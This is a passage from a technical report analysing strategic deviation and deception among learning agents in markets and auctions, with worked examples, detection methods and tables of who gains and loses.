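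| $\delta$ | Price of firm 1 (deceived) | Price of firm 2 (deceiver) | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.4 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 992 | 413 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

Under the milder deception, firm 1's profit also rises, at the buyers' expense, so firm 1 would see no sign of trouble in its profits. At $\delta = 0.79$, firm 1 loses from the deception. It could earn 1,457 by cutting its price to 47.1, but it concludes from its own experiments that 58.3 is best.

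Tang and colleagues find that a deceiver with the same unit costs as its rival can reach any profit target in this market. This result reflects the model more than real markets, because the model assumes that buyers never leave, however high prices go.

### Why the result is an equilibrium of another game

Firm 1 ends up where it would if its profit were

$$\tilde{\pi}_1 = \pi_1 + \frac{\delta}{2p}(x_1 - 30)^2,$$

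where $p = 0.2$ measures the buyers' preference for firm 1. The slope of the added term is exactly the false part of firm 1's estimate. The final prices are therefore a Nash equilibrium of a market in which firm 1 earned $\tilde{\pi}_1$ and firm 2 earned its real profit.

A firm stops adjusting its price wherever it estimates that the slope of its payoff is zero, which can happen at a minimum as well as a maximum. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish a "deceptive Nash equilibrium", any point at which the deceived learning process stably comes to rest, from a true equilibrium of the altered game. In the two-firm market, $\tilde{\pi}_1$ has a maximum as long as $\delta$ is below 2, and here it is only 0.79.

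Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, prove that for markets with any number of firms, a $\delta$ between 0 and 2 in magnitude is enough, except at special values where the equations have no unique solution. In their simulation of three firms, firm 1 deceives firm 3 and raises its own profit from 951 to its target of 1,200. This requires a $\delta$ of 2.486, which is outside the theorem's range. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and firm 3's altered profit still has a peak at this value (original check).

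### What the deceiver has to know

Unlike Yao and colleagues' outsider, the deceiver doesn't need to know anyone's payoff function, only how its victim experiments. In the 2024 paper, where all wobbles have the same size, it needs to know the frequency of the victim's wobble and, roughly, its timing. The effect disappears only if the deceiver's copy of the wobble is out of step by a quarter of a cycle or an odd multiple of that. In the three-firm paper, the deceiver must also know the size of the victim's wobble.

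Tang and colleagues compare the wobble to a secret key, which the firm uses both to encode its experiment and to decode the result. If prices are public, a fixed frequency is a poor secret, because anyone could detect it in the victim's price record.

Random experiments are harder to copy. In Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, the deceiver has to measure the victim's random signal in real time and know both its size and the function the victim applies to it. This suggests that participants in games played in simultaneous rounds can protect themselves simply by making a fresh private draw every round. A rival then sees each draw only after it has acted, and past draws carry no information about the next one.

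### What gives a deviator away

If a participant consistently acts on false payoffs, the others can't detect it by watching its actions for longer, asking it for more messages or demanding proof that it executed the rule. But many deviators don't imitate an honest participant that carefully. Shah and Marden's self-interested deviator, the one with the substitute rule, abandons mutual cooperation about once in three rounds. An honest participant who disliked cooperating might change its action as often for a while, but it would eventually accept its payoff and then tend to repeat the same action for thousands of rounds. No payoffs make an honest participant keep changing its action that often forever, so an observer who saw every action could eventually tell the two apart.

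Neighbours can also detect a participant that ignores them. In the update that Chen and Wang study, if a participant keeps its estimate at 10 while the weighted average rises from 4 to 9, a step size of 0.1 implies that its gradient changed from −60 to −10. Apart from noise, the gradient should have stayed the same because the estimate did (original arithmetic). A neighbour could notice the inconsistency if it knew everything the participant had received and that the participant's error function was smooth.

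A deviator cannot pass as an honest participant with different payoffs if the others know its payoffs exactly. If firm 2 knew that firm 1's costs were zero, it could work out that firm 1's best reply to 1/4 is 3/8, so a steady output of 1/2 would clearly break the rule. Approximate knowledge limits the deception but does not prevent it. If firm 2 knows firm 1's unit cost only to within 0.05, firm 1 can pretend that its cost is 0.05 lower than it is, a fifth of the original distortion, and still collect 36% of the gain (original arithmetic).

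Knowing the payoffs can also lead an investigator to suspect the wrong participant. In the deceptive market with prices of 58.3 and 44.1, firm 2's average price is an exact best reply and firm 1's is far too high to be one. An investigator who knew both firms' costs but looked only at average prices would suspect firm 1, which is the victim.

**Auditing the data** works when the auditor looks early or tests alternatives. In Yao and colleagues' attack, the discrepancy is largest at the start, when firm 1 records a profit of 0.080 but earns 0.111. Once play has settled, the recorded and true profits agree, so an audit of the latest accounts would find nothing wrong. The auditor could still catch the alteration by having firm 1 produce 3/8 for a round while firm 2 stayed at 1/4. Firm 1's true profit would be 0.141, but the altered record would show 0.109 (this report's arithmetic). If firm 1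 is itself falsifying the data, its accounts may be accurate, so the auditor has to check the numbers that its update rule actually uses.

Correlated signals can help expose a deviator even when nobody can observe payoffs. Suppose two bidders' values for an advertising slot are each equally likely to be 1 or 2 in every auction, and agree 80% of the time. If both bidders are honest, their reports should agree in about 80 of 100 auctions. If one always acts as if its value were 2, they would agree in about 50, far fewer than chance would explain. A bidder that lies in only a tenth of the auctions in which its value is 1 is much harder to catch. Agreement drops only to 77%, and the others would need about 1,600 auctions to be reasonably sure. (These are original calculations, using a threshold of three standard deviations.) The test also needs values that change from one auction to the next,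 because a bidder whose value never changes provides only one observation, however many rounds it plays.

Copying the wobble makes firm 2's price correlate with firm 1's wobble, which firm 1 can detect by multiplying the two and averaging over time. The average is close to zero for an honest rival and $a\delta/2$ for the deceiver. With the paper's wobble size of 0.05, $a\delta/2$ is only about 0.02 on a price of 44, so firm 1 might need thousands of observations in a noisy market.

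If firm 1 can't see firm 2's price, it can switch to a new frequency without warning. Until firm 2 learned the new frequency, firm 1's experiments would measure the true slope of its profit. At a price of 58.3, profit falls by about 112 for each unit increase in price, whereas experiments at the old frequency had measured a slope of zero (original arithmetic). Using only its own payoffs, firm 1 would know that something had been responding to its old signal and could correct its price.

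## How far are the others moved, and who loses?

An undetectable deviation matters only if it harms somebody. Researchers often judge harm by how far play moves from the Nash equilibrium, although the participants, or the people who trade with them, may be better off away from it. Yao and colleagues count their attack as a success because it moves play at least a certain distance, and Gadjov and Pavel count their defence as a success because play still reaches equilibrium.

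### One bidder commits in the proportional auction

In the running example, the bidders value the resource at 2 and 1. Suppose one of them abandons the update rule and fixes its bid for good, and the other finds its best reply. (The calculations in this example are original arithmetic.)

If bidder 1 fixes $b_1$, bidder 2's slope is zero when $b_1/(b_1+b_2)^2 = 1$. Its best reply is therefore $b_2 = \sqrt{b_1} - b_1$, or zero once $b_1$ reaches 1. The two bids add up to $\sqrt{b_1}$, so bidder 1 earns

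$$u_1 = \frac{2b_1}{\sqrt{b_1}} - b_1 = 2\sqrt{b_1} - b_1 ,$$

which is highest at $b_1 = 1$. Bidding more than 1 only adds to the cost, because bidder 2 has already dropped out.

If bidder 2 fixes $b_2$ instead, bidder 1's best reply solves $2b_2/(b_1+b_2)^2 = 1$, and the bids add up to $\sqrt{2b_2}$. Bidder 2 earns

$$u_2 = \frac{b_2}{\sqrt{2b_2}} - b_2 = \sqrt{b_2/2} - b_2 ,$$

which is highest at $b_2 = 1/8$. Bidder 1 then bids 3/8.

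| | Equilibrium | Bidder 1 commits | Bidder 2 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids of 1 and 2 | 4/9, 2/9 | 1, 0 | 3/8, 1/8 |
| Bidder 1's payoff | 8/9 | 1 | 9/8 |
| Bidder 2's payoff | 1/9 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Seller's revenue | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total, including the seller | 5/3 | 2 | 7/4 |

Each bidder wants the other to bid less. Near the equilibrium, bidder 2 bids less when bidder 1 bids more, so bidder 1 commits to a high bid. Bidder 1, however, bids less when bidder 2 bids less, so bidder 2 commits to a low bid.

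When bidder 1 commits, bidder 2 loses its entire payoff, and the seller gains three times as much as bidder 1 does. When bidder 2 commits, both bidders gain and the seller loses revenue. Bidder 2 gains 1/72, while bidder 1 gains 17/72 just by following its rule. Total welfare, including the seller's revenue, rises in both cases because bidder 1, which values the resource more, gets a larger share of it.

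A fault can do much more damage than a self-interested deviation. If bidder 1's software jams at a bid of 0.01, bidder 2 responds with 0.09 and gets nine tenths of the resource. Bidder 2's payoff rises from 0.11 to 0.81, bidder 1's falls from 0.89 to 0.19, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.67 to 0.10. The total for all three falls from 1.67 to 1.10.

Play converges in all these cases because a rival that doesn't change its play is easy to learn against. For example, if bidder 1 keeps its bid at 1 and bidder 2 uses gradient bidding with a step size of 0.2, bidder 2's bid falls from 0.222 to 0.006 in eight updates.

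A bidder needs a fairly good idea of its rival's value to profit from committing. If bidder 2's value were 1.5 instead of 1, bidder 1 would earn 0.633 by holding its bid at 1, less than the 0.653 it would earn in equilibrium.

### Several update rules in one auction

In the ten-bidder simulations by Ben Mazziane and colleagues, a bidder using a different update rule disrupted convergence but barely changed average payoffs. These never fell below 0.64, compared with 0.655 in equilibrium. Each bidder's value was 100 times the logarithm of its share, and bids had to be between 1 and 400. The results are averages over ten runs of 3,000 rounds, each with random starting bids.

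Besides gradient bidding and best replies, the simulations included dual averaging, which adds up all the slopes a bidder has seen and sets the bid in proportion to the total. When all ten bidders used best replies, they were almost exactly at equilibrium after 7 rounds. Gradient bidding took 19 rounds with shrinking steps and 240 with fixed ones, and dual averaging took 311 with fixed steps. With shrinking steps, dual averaging had not reached equilibrium after 3,000 rounds, but bidders earned about as much on average as they did with fixed steps. A group can therefore fail to converge even when no bidder deviates, and its members can lose little as a result.

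In the mixed groups, who gained depended on which rule was in the minority:

- Bidders using best replies earned more than the equilibrium payoff in every mixture.
- Bidders using gradient steps or dual averaging earned less than the equilibrium payoff when they made up under 30% of the group, and sometimes earned more when they made up a larger share.
- In mixtures of gradient bidding and dual averaging, bids settled only if each rule had at least a fifth of the bidders. The majority then earned more than in equilibrium and the minority less.

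A lone bidder that switched from gradient steps to best replies would therefore gain slightly, and one that switched the other way would mainly hurt itself.

The payoff scale makes these differences look smaller than they are. It runs from the worst payoff any bidder could get to the best, and the worst, which comes from bidding 1 while nine rivals bid 400, is so low that ordinary outcomes fall close together on the scale. In the simulation's original units, each bidder pays 90 in equilibrium, and a drop from 0.655 to 0.64 is worth about 11, or an eighth of that payment (original arithmetic). Payoffs also swung widely around their averages. When nine bidders used best replies, the tenth bidder's payoff repeatedly fell far below its equilibrium level.

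Bidders can earn payoffs above the equilibrium level because the equilibrium is not their best outcome. If all ten bid the minimum, each would score about 0.77, and the seller would collect 10 a round instead of 900 (original arithmetic). Ben Mazziane and colleagues compare only the bidders' payoffs, so their results don't show whether the seller did badly under the mixtures that benefited bidders.

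### Lying to one's own bidding program

Advertisers usually tell a program what a click is worth to them, and the program bids for them in a long series of auctions. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) examines whether users should tell the truth to programs that follow no-regret rules. Lying to the program about the value of a click is a payoff misreport.

The answer depends on the auction format and reverses the usual advice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding their true values. Programs that bid for users behave differently. Suppose two users with values of 1 and 0.5 report truthfully to programs that use multiplicative weights, the rule that favours actions with high past payoffs.

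1. At first, each program bids at random between 0 and the value it was given.
2. The first program finds that any bid above 0.5 always wins, and soon stops bidding less.
3. The second program now loses every time. All its bids earn zero, so it has nothing more to learn and keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the higher bids.
4. The first user pays these losing bids, which average about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

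The seller therefore loses almost half its revenue when everybody complies. Three other no-regret rules gave average prices between 0.26 and 0.27.

In a first-price auction, the second program still has a reason to bid up to 0.5 because it wins whenever the first bids less. The first program therefore settles just above 0.5. The table shows the effect on a user whose true value is 0.4 and whose rival's value is 0.5. The last two rows are this report's own calculations from the simulated prices.

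| | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average price with values of 1 and 0.5 | about 0.27 | about 0.5 |
| Payoff of the user worth 0.4 if honest | 0 | about 0 |
| Payoff of the user worth 0.4 if it claims 1 | about 0.13 | about −0.1 |

The lie in the second-price auction hurts the rival most. With honest reports, the rival wins at an average price between 0.2 and 0.4 and earns between 0.1 and 0.3 a round. The lie reduces these earnings to zero. The item also goes to a bidder who values it less, so welfare including the seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The seller might gain or lose, depending on where the honest price falls in that range.

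The low price in second-price auctions depends on how the programs start. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work by Feng and colleagues showing that programs learn to bid their values if they all first bid at random for a long period. During that period, the weaker program wins often enough to learn that higher bids are better.

The result for first-price auctions is also limited, because Kolumbus and Nisan prove it only for mean-based rules, and only if the distribution of bids settles. Other no-regret programs could keep the price low. For example, if both users have a value of 1, their programs could make the same bid as each other in every round, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 a quarter of the time each. Neither would have any regret, and the seller would receive about 0.46 a round on average instead of 1.

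### When more than one user lies

Kolumbus and Nisan also study an auction for two advertising slots, in which the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. Both users value a click at 1, and each pays its own bid for every click. If both tell the truth, their programs bid almost the same amount in each round. The bids climb together to about 0.5, drop back to 0 and start again. They never settle, but their long-run distribution is stable enough for Kolumbus and Nisan to find formulas for average payoffs. The formulas are unproven but closely match the simulations. The middle row below is this report's own calculation from these formulas.

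| What the users report | User 1 earns | User 2 earns | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| A very high value and 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| A very high value and 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A single liar gains 0.17, almost all of it from the seller. User 2's best response is to understate its value, which barely changes its own payoff but moves another 0.14 from the seller to user 1. Neither user can then gain by changing its report, and the seller gets 11% of the total, compared with 33% in the auction's Nash equilibrium. The users would still have to agree on who exaggerates. If both claimed a value of 4, each would lose about 0.17 a round (original arithmetic).

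The same pattern appears in the proportional auction (this report's own calculation, assuming that the programs reach the equilibrium for the values they are given). Bidder 2 can reach its Stackelberg outcome by telling its program that the resource is worth 2/3 instead of 1. Bidder 1 gets closer to its own Stackelberg outcome the more it overstates its value. If both bidders choose what to report and the programs accept no value above 10, neither gains by changing its report when bidder 1 reports 10 and bidder 2 reports about 0.53. Bidder 1 then earns 1.425, bidder 2 earns 0.025, and the seller collects 0.5. The seller gains if only bidder 1 misreports but loses if both do.

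*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the incentive to lie is common outside auctions. In some games, one user has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Even that user gains by misreporting if the Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest equilibrium and the program accepts a wide enough range of reports. The lie makes the user's own program play something other than the dominant action, and the other program adapts. In one example, both users lie and both end up better off than if they had told the truth.

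In other games, the liars hurt each other. In a version of the two-firm market with unit costs of 1/2, a single firm that understates its cost again gains at its rival's expense. If both firms choose their reports, however, both claim 2/5 and each earns only 1/50, compared with 1/36 if both are honest. Buyers benefit, because the price falls from 0.667 to 0.625 when one firm lies and to 0.6 when both do. (The prices are original arithmetic.)

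### Holding back demand in a clock auction

In a clock auction, an auctioneer sells several identical items by announcing a rising price. At each price, bidders say how many items they want, and they can't increase their demand later. The auction ends once total demand no longer exceeds supply, and winners pay the final price for each item they get. The French government sold 5G frequencies this way in 2020.

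The simplest rule is straightforward bidding, in which a bidder asks for the number of items that would be most profitable if the auction ended immediately. Zeroual, Akian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions*, work out what one bidder should do if all the others follow this rule.

A small example shows how a bidder can gain by departing from straightforward bidding when the other bidder follows it (original arithmetic). Two licences are for sale, starting at a price of 1. Bidder A values a first licence at 10 and a second at 8, and bidder B wants only one, which it values at 7. If both bid straightforwardly, A asks for two and B for one until the price reaches 7, when B drops out. A pays 14 for licences worth 18 and gains 4. If A asks for only one licence, the auction ends at once at a price of 1. A then gains 9 and B gains 6 instead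 of nothing, but the seller collects 2 instead of 14. The licences' combined value to the bidders falls only from 18 to 17.

In a real auction, A wouldn't know B's value. Zeroual and colleagues assume that the deviator knows only how its rivals' values are distributed and sees total demand after each round. They calculate its best demand by working backwards from the highest price at which it might still want something. At each price, the deviator weighs the profit from giving up items now against the chance that its rivals will soon give some up instead.

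The simulations of this strategy use 11 blocks of spectrum, an opening price of 70 and price steps of 3, as in the French auction. The bidders' valuations are invented, because telecoms companies keep theirs secret. In one set of 10,000 simulated auctions, the deviator earned 88% of what it could have earned by knowing its rivals' values exactly when it bid straightforwardly, and 94–95% when it used the optimal strategy. Deviating therefore gains it about 7%, but only if it correctly estimates the distribution of its rivals' values.

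The rivals do not lose in this case. A bidder following the optimal strategy never demands more blocks than it would by bidding straightforwardly, so the final price is never higher, and a lower price never hurts straightforward bidders. Zeroual and colleagues also prove that the deviator's expected gain doesn't fall if its rivals start to hold back too. Bidders therefore have no reason to stop this kind of deviation from spreading, although it tends to reduce the seller's revenue.

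### When the buyers pay

The most serious harm to outsiders appears in the two-seller model in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024). Each seller sets a price between 0 and 1 in every round. Buyers will pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller, and production costs nothing. If both sellers use mean-based no-regret rules, each learns to undercut the other, and prices eventually fall almost to zero.

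Now suppose one seller abandons its learning rule and draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. A learner that charges $p$ makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it settles on a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4. The deviator undercuts it in half the rounds, at an average price of 1/4, and earns 1/8. Buyers now pay 3/8 on average instead of almost nothing (original arithmetic).

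The deviator can do better with a different distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best one numerically for up to 200 price levels. If prices can take any value, a short calculation gives almost the same answer (original arithmetic):

1. The deviator chooses a number $c$ and draws its prices so that the chance of exceeding any price $p$ between $c$ and 1 is $c/p$. This means that it charges the top price with probability $c$.
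2. A learner that charges $p$ makes the sale with probability $c/p$, so it earns $c$ on average whichever price it picks. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes it prefer a price just below 1.
3. The deviator then undercuts the learner except when it charges the top price. It earns $c\ln(1/c)$ on average, which is highest at $c = 1/e$.

Each seller earns $1/e$, or about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. The learner gains as much as the deviator. The 0.74 figure comes from computations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who prove only that prices stay above some much smaller fraction of the maximum.

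Economists usually say that sellers collude only if they threaten to punish anyone who cuts prices. The deviator here makes no threats, since its prices don't depend on what the learner does. If the learner has no swap regret, the deviator's fixed distribution is close to the best possible strategy against it, and the learner's rule is close to a best response to that distribution, so the two strategies are close to an equilibrium. Such a rule protects the learner from manipulation without protecting the buyers.

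Some researchers have suggested that regulators could use swap regret as a test for collusion. The learner would pass this test, but the deviator would fail it. Since the learner charges almost 1, the deviator would appear to have given up about 0.6 a round by not always charging slightly less than the learner (original arithmetic). It could never have earned this money, because the learner would have lowered its own price in response. The test would still correctly identify the deviator, provided the regulator applied it to both sellers.

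This deviation raises the sellers' combined payoff from almost zero to 0.74. The buyers lose as much as the sellers gain, because the model assumes that they purchase the same amount at any price up to 1, so total welfare does not change. In a real market, some buyers would purchase less at the higher price, and total welfare would fall.

The comparison with competitive prices also needs caution, because the theorem that two learners end up at those prices doesn't establish that they would do so in any realistic period without the deviator. With 20 price levels, the theorem's bound on how long this takes exceeds $10^{78}$ rounds (original arithmetic), although actual learning may be much faster.

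### Evidence from real markets

The payoff figures in these examples all come from theory or simulation. Kolumbus and Nisan cite two analyses of large advertising datasets, by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) and by Noti and Syrgkanis (2021), which found that bids were consistent with no-regret learning. This supports the assumption that real bidders resemble the learners in these models, but neither analysis isolates a single deviator or shows what one would gain. Measuring that gain would require knowing when one bidder changed its rule and that its value had not changed at the same time.

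The table shows changes in average payoff per round, some as numbers and some in words. The changes are relative to compliance, except for the proportional auction with identical values and the two sellers, where they are relative to equilibrium or competitive prices.

| Case | Deviator | Other participants | Third parties | Does play converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional auction, high-value bidder commits | +0.11 | −0.11 | Seller +0.33 | Yes, away from equilibrium |
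| Proportional auction, low-value bidder commits | +0.01 | +0.24 | Seller −0.17 | Yes, away from equilibrium |
| Proportional auction, high-value bidder jams at 0.01 | −0.70 | +0.70 | Seller −0.57 | Yes, away from equilibrium |
| One best-reply bidder among nine gradient bidders | Slight gain | Close to equilibrium | Seller's revenue not reported | Bids appear to settle away from equilibrium |
| One gradient bidder among nine best-reply bidders | Slight loss | Slight gain | Seller's revenue not reported | No, the gradient bidder's bids oscillate |
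| Second-price auction, user worth 0.4 claims 1 | +0.13 | −0.1 to −0.3 | Seller may gain or lose | The distribution of bids does |
| Two advertising slots, one user exaggerates | +0.17 | −0.02 | Seller −0.15 | Only the long-run distribution of bids |
| Clock auction, one bidder holds back | About 7% more | Never worse off | Price the same or lower | The auction ends, no later than before |
| Two sellers, one stops learning | +0.37 | +0.37 | Buyers −0.74 | The learner settles near the top price |
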